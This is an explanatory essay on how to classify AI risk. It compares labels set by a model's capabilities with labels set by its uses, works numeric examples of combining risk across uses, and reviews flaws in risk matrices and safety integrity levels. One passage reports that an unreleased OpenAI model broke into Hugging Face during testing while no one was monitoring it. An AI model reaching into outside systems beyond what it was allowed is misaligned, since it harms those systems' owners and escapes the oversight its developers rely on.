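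If the harm depends on facts that the model doesn't have, better training won't remove it. Most models will refuse some innocent people and help some guilty ones, in proportions that depend on how cautious the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also consider compute thresholds arbitrary, including the figure of 10^26 that policymakers seemed to be settling on at the time.

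They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented. A developer may still want its model to refuse all nudes, because that inconveniences users much less than refusing all emails.

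The essay is mainly about misuse and makes weaker claims about accidents and bias. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) goes further, arguing that a model that is low-risk on its own can become dangerous as part of a larger decision process. Paz offers no data on how often this happens, though the call centre is a plausible case.

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor again argued that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. They concluded more broadly that governments should put more effort into making society resilient to misuse and less into keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

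Their 2024 example about biological weapons holds up less well today than the one about phishing. They argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Developers have since written thresholds that include these steps. Anthropic asks whether a model could help a well-funded team get all the way from designing a new weapon to deploying it, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. The test compares this with what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, so a model that passes offers much more than a search engine does.

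Narayanan and Kapoor were still right that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Anthropic deals with this by running separate filters on its models and exempting trusted users, such as legitimate researchers. These measures provide some of the missing context outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The capability level determines only whether the company needs such safeguards.

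### When the worst case is a fair basis for a label

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply published in May 2024, argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which harms should be addressed at which level. The answer depends largely on how bad the worst use would be and on whether the developer can see or limit what people do with the model.

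A company that runs a model on its own servers can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and it can suspend the account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Two companies could therefore offer equally capable models that pose very different risks.

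When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy it, run it privately and train it to stop refusing. The developer can't monitor requests, close accounts or recall the model. The model may be used in any context, so there is no particular one to assess. It is therefore reasonable to ask what the most dangerous user could do with it, which depends mostly on its capabilities. For most harms, the worst user would be a poor guide to a model's overall risk, but the exception is a harm as severe as a pandemic, which no amount of everyday benefit would offset.

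Theft can put a closed model in the same position. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry therefore cover the theft of weights as well as misuse by customers, and call for stronger security as capabilities grow. A company has to decide how well to guard a model before it knows how a thief would use it.

Even a worst-case assessment needs a baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor propose judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A release adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public. Using this approach, they and their collaborators found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial amount in sexual images made without consent. The finding about software flaws dates from before OpenAI had a model that could find and exploit them unaided,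 and it probably wouldn't hold for an open model with Astra's abilities.

A model can also do damage before it has any customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A use-based rule would have had no deployer or intended purpose to examine. A more accurate capability estimate might have led OpenAI to watch the model more closely, but so might a rule requiring monitoring during tests.

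OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent extra computing. OpenAI also said in August it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. It still used the High and Critical levels in its November ratings.

The case for labelling the model is strongest for biological weapons, especially when the developer releases the weights, and for models that might act dangerously on their own. For phishing, propaganda and cheating at school, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument, because the dangerous ability is just the ability to write well, and a label based on that would cover nearly every good language model.

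Cyberattacks fall in between, because defenders use the same skill to find and repair flaws that attackers use to find and exploit them. OpenAI wants defenders to have this capability first. A Critical rating is a good reason to protect the weights and check who gets full access, but it doesn't show that a particular customer is doing anything dangerous.

Developers' capability levels are meant only for severe or catastrophic harms, not for those in the EU's list of high-risk uses, such as unfair hiring. Testing a model can help with those harms too, for instance by showing how often it gives wrong answers. But a call centre choosing between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra could learn from their capability levels only which one is better at AI research, not which one is more likely to fail to recognise a heart attack.

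## How many uses are combined into one risk figure

A general assistant poses a different risk in each context of use, so anyone who gives it a single label has to combine several risk figures into one. The usual choices are the average, the worst case, a percentile and the total over a year. Two people who agree on the facts can put the same assistant in opposite tiers if they choose different measures.

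For each context of use c, let p(c) be its share of all uses, q(c) the probability that one use causes harm, and s(c) the severity of that harm in euros. The expected harm per use is

r(c) = q(c) × s(c)

If a use can go wrong in several ways, r(c) is the sum of these products. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk with a statistical model, also defines risk as expected harm, which changes with the data, the algorithm and the conditions of deployment.

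The probability q(c) depends on people as well as software. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) takes a three-part definition of probability from technical standards: exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose 5 per cent of emergency callers are in immediate danger, the software ranks 4 per cent of those too low, and staff fail to catch half of these mistakes in time. Multiplying the three gives a probability of 0.1 per cent per call. A centre whose staff caught nine mistakes in ten would have a fifth of the risk with the same software.

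### A worked example

The table gives invented numbers for one month of an assistant with the four uses.

| Use | Uses | Probability of harm per use | Severity | Expected harm per use | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 900,000 | 0.00001 | €10 | €0.0001 | €90 |
| Document summaries | 90,000 | 0.001 | €100 | €0.10 | €9,000 |
| Job screening | 9,900 | 0.01 | €5,000 | €50 | €495,000 |
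| Emergency calls | 100 | 0.001 | €5,000,000 | €5,000 | €500,000 |

The expected harm is €1,004,090 over a million uses, or about €1 per use. Job screening and emergency calls make up 1 per cent of the uses and account for 99 per cent of the harm.

Suppose a regulator calls an assistant high-risk if its expected harm is at least €10 per use. The mean, the sum of p(c) × r(c) over all four uses, is €1, which makes the assistant low-risk. The maximum is €5,000, 500 times the threshold, which makes it high-risk. A percentile can give either answer. The 95th percentile, the level that 95 per cent of uses don't exceed, is €0.10, while the 99.5th is €50, and there's no technical reason to prefer either. The yearly total is about €12 million, which would need its own threshold because the €10 threshold is per use.

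### Mean, total and maximum

Harmless uses dilute the mean. If the assistant did only job screening and emergency calls, its mean would be €99.50 per use and it would be high-risk. Adding recipes and summaries lowers the mean to €1 without making any applicant or caller safer, so a provider could leave the high-risk tier by attracting more harmless use.

The total doesn't have this problem, and it helps regulators see where they could prevent the most harm. But the total depends on sales, which a provider can't know before launch, and a provider could halve it by selling the assistant as two products.

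The EU's approach to general assistants is closest to taking the maximum risk across uses. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, one kind of high-risk use that the provider hasn't excluded makes the whole assistant high-risk, however small its share of total use.

The US government has a similar rule for computer security. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires federal agencies to rate the damage a security breach could do as low, moderate or high. A system gets the highest rating of any type of information on it. In one example, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality, and routine administrative information, rated low, so the whole system is rated moderate for confidentiality. The agency rates integrity and availability separately,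 so it doesn't have to merge different kinds of damage.

Using the maximum risk makes sense for computer security because everything on a system shares the same defences. An intruder who gets the password file through a minor administrative page may also get the contracts on the same system. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe doesn't endanger an emergency caller in this way. The maximum is a good guide to protections that all the uses share, such as keeping the assistant running, but a poor guide to protections that staff apply to one answer at a time.

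A rule like NIST's also spares an agency from having to quantify harm, since it can find the worst rating without knowing how much worse it is than the next, whereas it would need actual amounts to calculate a mean. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the Commission thought it couldn't put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do, and one ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Gasiola and his colleagues suggest ranking the severity of such harms instead, perhaps with a coarse scale, but multiplying a rank by a probability doesn't give an expected harm.

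The maximum is also flawed because it depends on how finely someone divides the uses. If half the harm from emergency calls came from the 1 per cent of calls that arrive while the software is failing, those calls would have an expected harm of €250,000 each. Listing them separately would multiply the maximum by fifty, even though the assistant had not changed.

Developers face the same choice when they summarise test results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models. The tool can combine safety scores by mean or by worst case, but even the worst-case option averages across test items, using the lowest score on each. Users can also choose how heavily a model's capability counts against it. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 65 gets a combined score of 90 if capability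 has no weight, 56 if it has half the weight and 35 if it has all of it.

### What it is worth to tell uses apart

Suppose a safeguard, such as a quick check by a person, costs €2 per use and prevents 80 per cent of the harm. Applying it to all one million uses would cost €2 million and prevent about €803,000 of harm, a net loss of about €1.2 million. Applying it only to job screening and emergency calls would cost €20,000 and prevent €796,000 of harm, a net gain of €776,000.

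No single label produces this result, because a label requires the safeguard for every use or for none. The safeguard costs €2 per use and prevents 80 per cent of the expected harm, so it is worth having when that harm exceeds €2.50 per use. The assistant's mean is €1, which correctly favours no safeguard if those are the only two options. But leaving out the safeguard entirely is a poor choice when someone could check just the 1 per cent of uses that matter.

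Without a way to tell the uses apart, the best option is to do nothing, for a gain of zero. The €776,000 is therefore also the most anyone should pay per month to separate them. This is about 78 cents per use of the assistant, enough to pay for a fairly elaborate sorting system.

Health economists have a similar problem when a treatment is good value for some patients and not for others. Espinoza, Manca and colleagues (2014), in *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis*, distinguish the value of using what is already known about subgroups from the value of gathering more evidence about them. The €776,000 is the first kind of value. More evidence would probably add little here, because rough estimates are good enough to separate uses that differ this much. Document summaries would have to be 25 times as harmful for the safeguard to be worth its cost, and job screening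 would have to be one-twentieth as harmful for the safeguard not to be.

Dividing uses into smaller groups can help a regulator, but only up to a point. In *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Ioannidis and Garber (2011) cite a comparison of two clot-dissolving drugs in which cost-effectiveness differed up to 16-fold between groups of heart attack patients. They also warn that, past a certain point, finer groups and thin evidence create too much uncertainty to help with decisions. The call centre in the example would see about one harmful mistake every ten months. Separating day calls from night calls might be feasible after some years, but a separate estimate for each hour would be mostly noise.

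### Missed cases and false alarms

The full €776,000 also assumes perfect sorting. If a detector finds a share d of the job screening and emergency calls, and wrongly flags a share f of the recipes and summaries, the gain is about

€776,000 × d − €1,973,000 × f

A detector that finds 90 per cent of the dangerous uses and flags 1 per cent of the others would gain about €679,000 if the cases it misses are a typical mixture. But a detector could find 99 per cent of the dangerous uses by recognising every job application and missing every emergency call. It would then lose more than half of the gain, because each missed call costs nearly €4,000 and each missed application only €38.

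OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains why rare uses are hard to detect without many false alarms. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Emergency calls are equally rare in the example, so a detector that found 99 of the 100 calls and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everything else would raise about a hundred false alarms for every call it found.

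The false alarms would cost at most €20,000 a month, while protecting the 99 calls would be worth about €396,000. One missed call costs as much as 2,000 false alarms, so the detector should flag anything that looks even slightly like an emergency. The calculation would change if the safeguard refused the request or closed the user's account, because false alarms would then do much more damage.

OpenAI already separates uses within one product. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to particular models mid-conversation. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. This is encouraging because the case for a targeted safeguard depends on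 it leaving harmless uses mostly unaffected.

### Which event the probability describes

A 40 per cent chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40 per cent of days like this one, or that it will rain for about 40 per cent of today. Gasiola and colleagues use this example to show that a probability means little until someone says which event it describes. For an AI system, the event could be harm from one interaction or harm from at least one interaction during a year.

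Measuring risk per year instead of per call can change the tier. The probability of harm is 0.1 per cent for one emergency call, but the call centre takes 1,200 calls a year, and the probability that at least one leads to harm is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. A regulator who reserves the top tier for harms that are more likely than not would place the call centre there only when using the yearly figure.

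*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents. If each step has a probability h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T, so an agent that works longer between reviews is more dangerous. Under this formula, when h is small, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although the paper describes it as rising faster than the number of steps. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If most of the harm came from one bad night at the call centre, the chance of a year without any harm would be above 30 per cent.

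Yearly probabilities can also be misleading. The assistant answers 10.8 million recipe questions a year and causes about 108 small harms, so at least one harm is practically certain. Recipe questions therefore have a higher yearly probability of harm than emergency calls, although a single recipe question is a hundred times less likely to lead to harm than a single call. Expected harm avoids this problem as long as it includes every harm. At an expected harm of €5,000 per call, 1,200 emergency calls come to €6 million a year, whether the regulator calculates per call or per year.

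OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT show how much a risk estimate depends on whether it counts users or messages. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but that only 0.05 per cent of messages showed suicidal thoughts or intent, even counting implicit signs. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages. Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was as common as suicidal intent among users, at 0.15 per cent, but less common among messages, at 0.03 per cent.

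Even when everyone agrees on which harmful event to assess, it may be too rare to measure. If the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent per call, a call centre has a better than one in three chance of seeing no harm in its first 1,000 calls. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a frequentist, who estimates probability from what has happened so far, could then put the probability of harm at zero, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate, would not. A cautious regulator might use the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range, which is about 0.3 per cent, so the expected harm per call could be anywhere from nothing to €15,000. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which firms choose whichever interpretation of probability suits them, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

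### Whether severity comes first

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for the misuse of AI, such as for cyberattacks, should be based on expected harm. It also separates the risk that AI adds from the risk that exists without it, a distinction that matters for accidents too. If human staff would make the same fatal mistake on 0.08 per cent of emergency calls, the software adds only 0.02 percentage points to the risk, and its additional expected harm is €1,000 per call instead of €5,000.

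In the example, job screening and emergency calls have almost the same expected harm, at €495,000 and €500,000 a month. But the first figure represents 99 unfair decisions a month and the second about one death every ten months. Ioannidis and Garber describe two operations with the same cost and the same average benefit, one of which kills 1 per cent of patients. A patient can reasonably prefer the other operation, and a regulator may likewise consider a use that risks deaths worse than one that doesn't, even when their expected harm is about the same.

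Gasiola and colleagues call the extreme version of this problem a blind spot. A €1 billion harm with a probability of one in a billion has an expected value of €1 per use, far below the €10 threshold. Alternatively, the regulator could take a severity-first approach, setting a minimum severity and estimating probabilities only for the systems that reach it. A probability-first approach sets a minimum probability and estimates severity only for the systems that reach it.

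Suppose the regulator in the example first drops every use with a severity below €1,000, then applies the €10 threshold to the rest. Job screening and emergency calls are then both high-risk. If the regulator instead starts by dropping every use with a probability below 0.5 per cent, it excludes emergency calls before considering how bad a mistake would be.

Assessing severity first can also miss risks. A use that did €100 of harm half the time would have an expected harm of €50, as much as job screening, but the regulator would rule it out as too mild before considering its probability. Gasiola and his colleagues give a realistic example in which each social media post affects a user's mental health only slightly but the effects add up. The regulator would at least consider the billion-euro harm, but it would still be missed if the second step were a threshold for expected harm. To catch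 it, the regulator would have to act on severity alone or accept a much lower threshold.

Gasiola and his colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts severity first, and also weighs risk against a system's benefits and the burden of regulation. Their best evidence is the Act's bans. With some exceptions, police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, however unlikely it is to harm a particular passer-by. They also note that the high-risk list contains only uses with severe effects. The bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities do depend on how likely significant harm is, but Gasiola and his colleagues regard that as a second step, after severity.

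This reading fits the high-risk tier less well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 52* page, lawmakers considered "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence" when listing uses as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page lists criteria for adding a use, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how intense and reversible the harm is, and how likely the benefits are. The Act doesn't rank these criteria or set a minimum severity.

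The exemption from the high-risk tier is harder to interpret. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an exempt system must pose no significant risk. Gasiola and his colleagues see this requirement as the point where a low probability of harm can matter. They are partly right, since a system with little influence on decisions is less likely to cause harm. But the four conditions for the exemption concern the system's task, so a low probability of harm isn't enough by itself to exempt a system.

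Lawmakers seem to have considered severity and probability together when they wrote the high-risk list. Providers mostly have to estimate severity and probability afterwards, when they assess and manage the risks of a high-risk system. According to Gasiola and his colleagues, the Commission still hasn't given a specific method for calculating those risks.

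## What safety engineering has learned from risk matrices and integrity levels

Safety engineers sorted risks into categories long before anyone proposed tiers for AI. One of their most common tools is the risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a category in each cell, usually shown as a colour. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), green means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that the company should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red that the company must act.

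A risk matrix and a tier such as "high risk" both combine likelihood and severity, but only the matrix shows how they are combined. This makes matrices easier to criticise, and much of the criticism also applies to any tier built from bands of likelihood and severity.

### When the colours agree with the numbers

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well a matrix's colours match the risks they are supposed to represent. He defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, with each on a scale from 0 to 1. He proposed three conditions for a sensible matrix, which the blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains with most of the proofs:

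- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: if likelihood and severity both rise steadily from a green cell to a red one, they pass through a cell of another colour on the way. A tiny increase can't turn green into red.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks have the same colour. Rectangular cells can't achieve this exactly, so Cox requires it only for the extremes. For example, a cell with risks as low as those in other green cells, and none as high as those in a red cell, must be green.

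These conditions rule out most colourings. On a plot of likelihood against severity, risks with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. Suppose a red cell and a green cell share an edge. The curve through the middle of that edge cuts both cells, so some points in the green cell lie above it and carry more risk than some points in the red cell, which lie below it. This violates weak consistency, so red and green cells cannot share an edge, and a matrix needs at least three colours.

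Red cells also can't appear in the row for the lowest likelihoods or the column for the lowest severities. Both contain risks close to zero, because even a terrible harm has a tiny product if its likelihood is tiny enough. For a 3×3 matrix with three colours, only one colouring satisfies all the conditions:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
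| 2/3 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 1/3 | Green | Green | Green |

The need for a third colour is awkward for a law that mainly divides systems into high-risk ones and the rest. If a regulator made that division with a two-colour grid, some systems outside the high-risk tier would pose greater risks than some inside it. The EU's list of high-risk uses isn't a grid, so Cox's proof doesn't apply to it directly. A regulator could also avoid the problem by drawing the line at a fixed expected harm, but that requires figures for likelihood and severity, and regulators use bands largely because they lack them.

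### A reversal on a matrix that follows the rules

Suppose one hazard has a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.95, and another has 0.35 for both. The first has a risk of 0.304 but falls in a green cell, while the second has a risk of 0.1225 and falls in a yellow cell. This is a rank reversal, in which the matrix puts the smaller risk in the higher category, although the larger one is about two and a half times as great.

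The colouring meets Cox's conditions. The greatest risk in a green cell is 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33, and the smallest in the red cell is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, so the matrix is weakly consistent. Yellow cells separate red from green in every upward direction, which satisfies betweenness. The first hazard's cell contains risks near zero and none as high as 0.44, so consistent colouring requires it to be green. The second hazard's cell may be yellow because it lies between green and red. Cox's conditions prevent reversals between red and green, but not between yellow and green or yellow and red.

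It is also strange to call a one-in-three chance of nearly the worst possible harm acceptable. Much of the problem comes from the equal bands, since few people would call a likelihood of 0.32 low when lives are at stake. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) argues more generally that likelihood and severity aren't enough to define risk, because people also differ in how much they want to avoid each outcome. He also argues that colours are meaningless when someone other than the decision-maker chooses them. A regulator who especially fears disasters would find the green cell even harder to defend.

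The same grid also puts risks of very different sizes in a single category, an effect called range compression. Yellow covers risks from 0.11 to 0.67, a sixfold range, and green covers risks from zero to 0.33.

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. The fraction depends on the grid and on how the hazards are spread over it. On the 3×3 grid above, with hazards spread evenly, the colours guarantee the right order only when one hazard is red and the other green, which happens in 12 per cent of pairs. In 43 per cent, both hazards have the same colour, so the matrix doesn't rank them. The other 44 per cent have neighbouring colours, and the order may be wrong.

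When hazards are spread evenly across the grid, the matrix puts only 2 or 3 per cent of pairs with neighbouring colours in the wrong order. Reversals are more common for unlikely but severe hazards. A random hazard in the bottom right cell poses more risk than a random hazard in the middle cell about 16 per cent of the time, even though the colours always rank it lower. Range compression is therefore the bigger problem on this grid, unless hazards cluster where reversals are common.

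### When the worst harms are the least likely

Hazards tend to cluster because severe ones are often rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015) that risk management contributes to this, since organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious harms. AI developers do the same when they concentrate their safeguards on the most dangerous requests.

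Cox showed that this can make a matrix "worse than useless". He used a 2×2 matrix that rates a hazard low if its likelihood and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose values above 0.5 count as high on each scale, and every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35, so its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.15, so its risk is 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium.

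The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because all the low-rated hazards have risks of at least 0.125 and all the medium-rated ones have smaller risks. Tossing a coin would give the right order half the time.

The 3×3 colouring above avoids this failure. When likelihood and severity add up to a fixed number, their product is greatest where they are equal, which is where the grid has its yellow and red cells. But other negative relationships between likelihood and severity still cause reversals, as the hazards at 0.32 and 0.35 show.

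Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on real data about infections from blood transfusions in Canada. They rated 12 infections, ranging from HIV, which was severe but very rare among donors, to the Epstein-Barr virus, which was mild but very common. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The low category included risks that differed a thousandfold, which is clear range compression. But there were no reversals, since every infection rated medium had a greater calculated risk than every infection rated low.

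The researchers got a reversal only by adding four invented infections, based on a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these fell in the medium category with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus in the low category had a risk of at least 3. The researchers concluded that Cox's problem was real but limited in practice, and advised against abandoning matrices altogether. Their conclusion seems fair, although a dozen infections are a small sample and the severity figures were judgments, with HIV counted as ten thousand times as severe as the mildest viruses.

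### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Engineers' own examples are less reassuring. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. Of the 407 published in 2000 or later, they kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. After they excluded papers that repeated the same example, 30 remained.

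All 30 matrices violated at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight, a yellow cell could contain a greater expected loss than the red cells. In one example, a 5 per cent chance of losing $250 million (an expected loss of $12.5 million) is yellow, while a 45 per cent chance of losing $25 million (an expected loss of $11.25 million) is red.

The clearest reversal involves an oil well with three possible accidents. The matrix had six bands for probability and six for cost, and engineers multiplied the two band numbers to get a score. The table compares the resulting ranks with the expected losses, using the middle of each cost band. The top cost band has no upper limit, so the researchers assumed a blowout would cost $50 million.

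| Accident | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Rank if 6 is the worst band | Rank if 1 is the worst band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 1st | 2nd |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 2nd | 3rd |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 3rd | 1st |

With 6 as the worst band, losing drilling fluid scores 5 × 4 = 20 and a blowout scores 2 × 6 = 12, so the company would deal with the blowout last. If the engineers reverse the numbering, with 1 as the worst band, the lowest score marks the worst risk. Losing drilling fluid then scores 2 × 3 = 6 and a blowout scores 5 × 1 = 5, so the blowout comes first. Five of the 30 papers numbered their bands this way.

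A method is unreliable if renumbering the bands changes its result. Band numbers only give an order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Adding them would at least give the same ranking whichever direction the bands are numbered, but it would still put the loss of drilling fluid first, since that scores 9 and each of the others scores 8.

Thomas and colleagues also tried wider and narrower bands. In three of the four versions they tested, the width affected which accident ranked first, second or third. Open-ended bands caused further range compression. A matrix whose top band starts at $20 million puts a loss just above that in the same category as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo disaster of 2010 cost BP.

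The review covers only papers that recommended matrices. It shows that the matrices were inconsistent, but not that anybody drilled a more dangerous well because of them. The researchers knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but few people seem to have looked, so the lack of such a study is only weak evidence that matrices don't help.

### Where people disagree about the inputs

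Even a well-designed matrix needs someone to decide what counts as one event. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

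Before rating likelihood or severity for an AI system, the assessor has to decide whether the ratings will cover a single use or a year of use.

People also disagree about what the labels mean. One of the oil and gas papers defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another defined it as more than once in ten years. Defining the labels doesn't fully solve this. In a study that Thomas and colleagues cite, researchers told people that "very likely" meant a probability above 0.9, but some still took it to mean as little as 0.43.

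Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, describe a survey of English hospitals in which 99 of the 100 that replied used a 5×5 matrix. The hospitals all scored each cell by multiplying its row and column numbers, but they drew the lines between colours differently, producing 28 different matrices. Two hospitals could therefore give a hazard the same score but different colours. The EU's fixed list of high-risk uses is meant to prevent this kind of disagreement.

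### The case for matrices

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices mainly as a way to keep a workshop on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent, and prompt discussions that can be more useful than the rating itself. He also considers them good value for simple or urgent risks, such as lifting heavy objects at work, where a detailed study might cost more than it was worth. He thinks critics overlook that a rating is supposed to be followed by a separate decision about what to do.

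A risk matrix is easier to defend when a team uses it to begin a discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance notes that a matrix can pick out hazards with serious consequences so that people study them in more detail. This defence is weaker for a legal tier, because the tier itself determines which duties apply. A company whose AI system is in the wrong tier can't reclassify it the way a factory manager can decide to treat a yellow cell as red.

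Better design can also fix some of the faults. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a matrix for weather warnings in which each severity band includes all the worse ones. Suppose instead that the bands are separate and any chance below 10 per cent is ignored. A forecast with a 9 per cent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would then produce no warning, while one with an 11 per cent chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would produce a yellow warning, even though the first forecast is more worrying.

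Taggart and Wilke would have the forecaster estimate the chance of at least moderate rain, at least severe rain, and extreme rain. The forecaster fills in one cell for each severity band above the lowest, and the highest warning level among those cells applies. The first forecast then has a 27 per cent chance of at least moderate rain, which is enough for a warning. An assessor could rate an emergency call system the same way, by estimating the chance of any harmful delay, of a delay that causes at least serious injury, and of a fatal delay.

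Their scheme also scores forecasts against the weather that follows, so that forecasters can improve. This is harder to copy when the harm being estimated is much rarer than rain. If a call centre has one fatal delay every ten months, as in the earlier example, its managers would need years to find out whether their estimates were any good.

### How well people read a matrix

Few experiments have tested whether matrices help people understand risk. In the larger of two online experiments in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), 1,426 members of the British public saw flood risks either in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short text, then answered 18 questions comparing risks. People with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people with the text 7.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

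People had difficulty partly because the axis numbered the likelihood bands 1 to 5, even though each band covered chances about five times as high as the band below. In a second experiment with 1,273 people, some saw the bands numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead. They scored 10.4 on average, compared with 7.6 for those who saw the original numbers. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the new numbers directly.

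The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, so engineers with a full matrix may well do better. But the results still suggest that evenly numbered levels mislead people about the size of the steps between them. The levels of an AI risk pyramid have no numbers that readers could use to correct that impression.

The Winton Centre, the Cambridge University group behind these experiments, also found that people preferred reducing a risk when that moved it into a cell of a different colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference. An organisation might therefore spend money getting a risk just below a boundary when it could prevent more harm elsewhere. Companies have an even stronger reason to do so when the boundary determines their legal duties.

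### One car, many levels

Safety standards have to settle what a risk category applies to, as well as how to choose it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has engineers rate individual hazardous events rather than the car as a whole. Each event combines a malfunction with a driving situation and is rated separately.

They use three scales. Severity, from S1 to S3, rates how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from E1 to E4, rates how often or for how long the car is in that situation. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, with C3 for events that drivers or others involved would find difficult or impossible to control. As Krisper explains, engineers in effect add the three numbers to find the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower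 totals, the standard requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

The ratings below are illustrative.

| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes hard by itself on a busy motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Car brakes hard by itself while parking | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Headlights fail on an unlit road | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |

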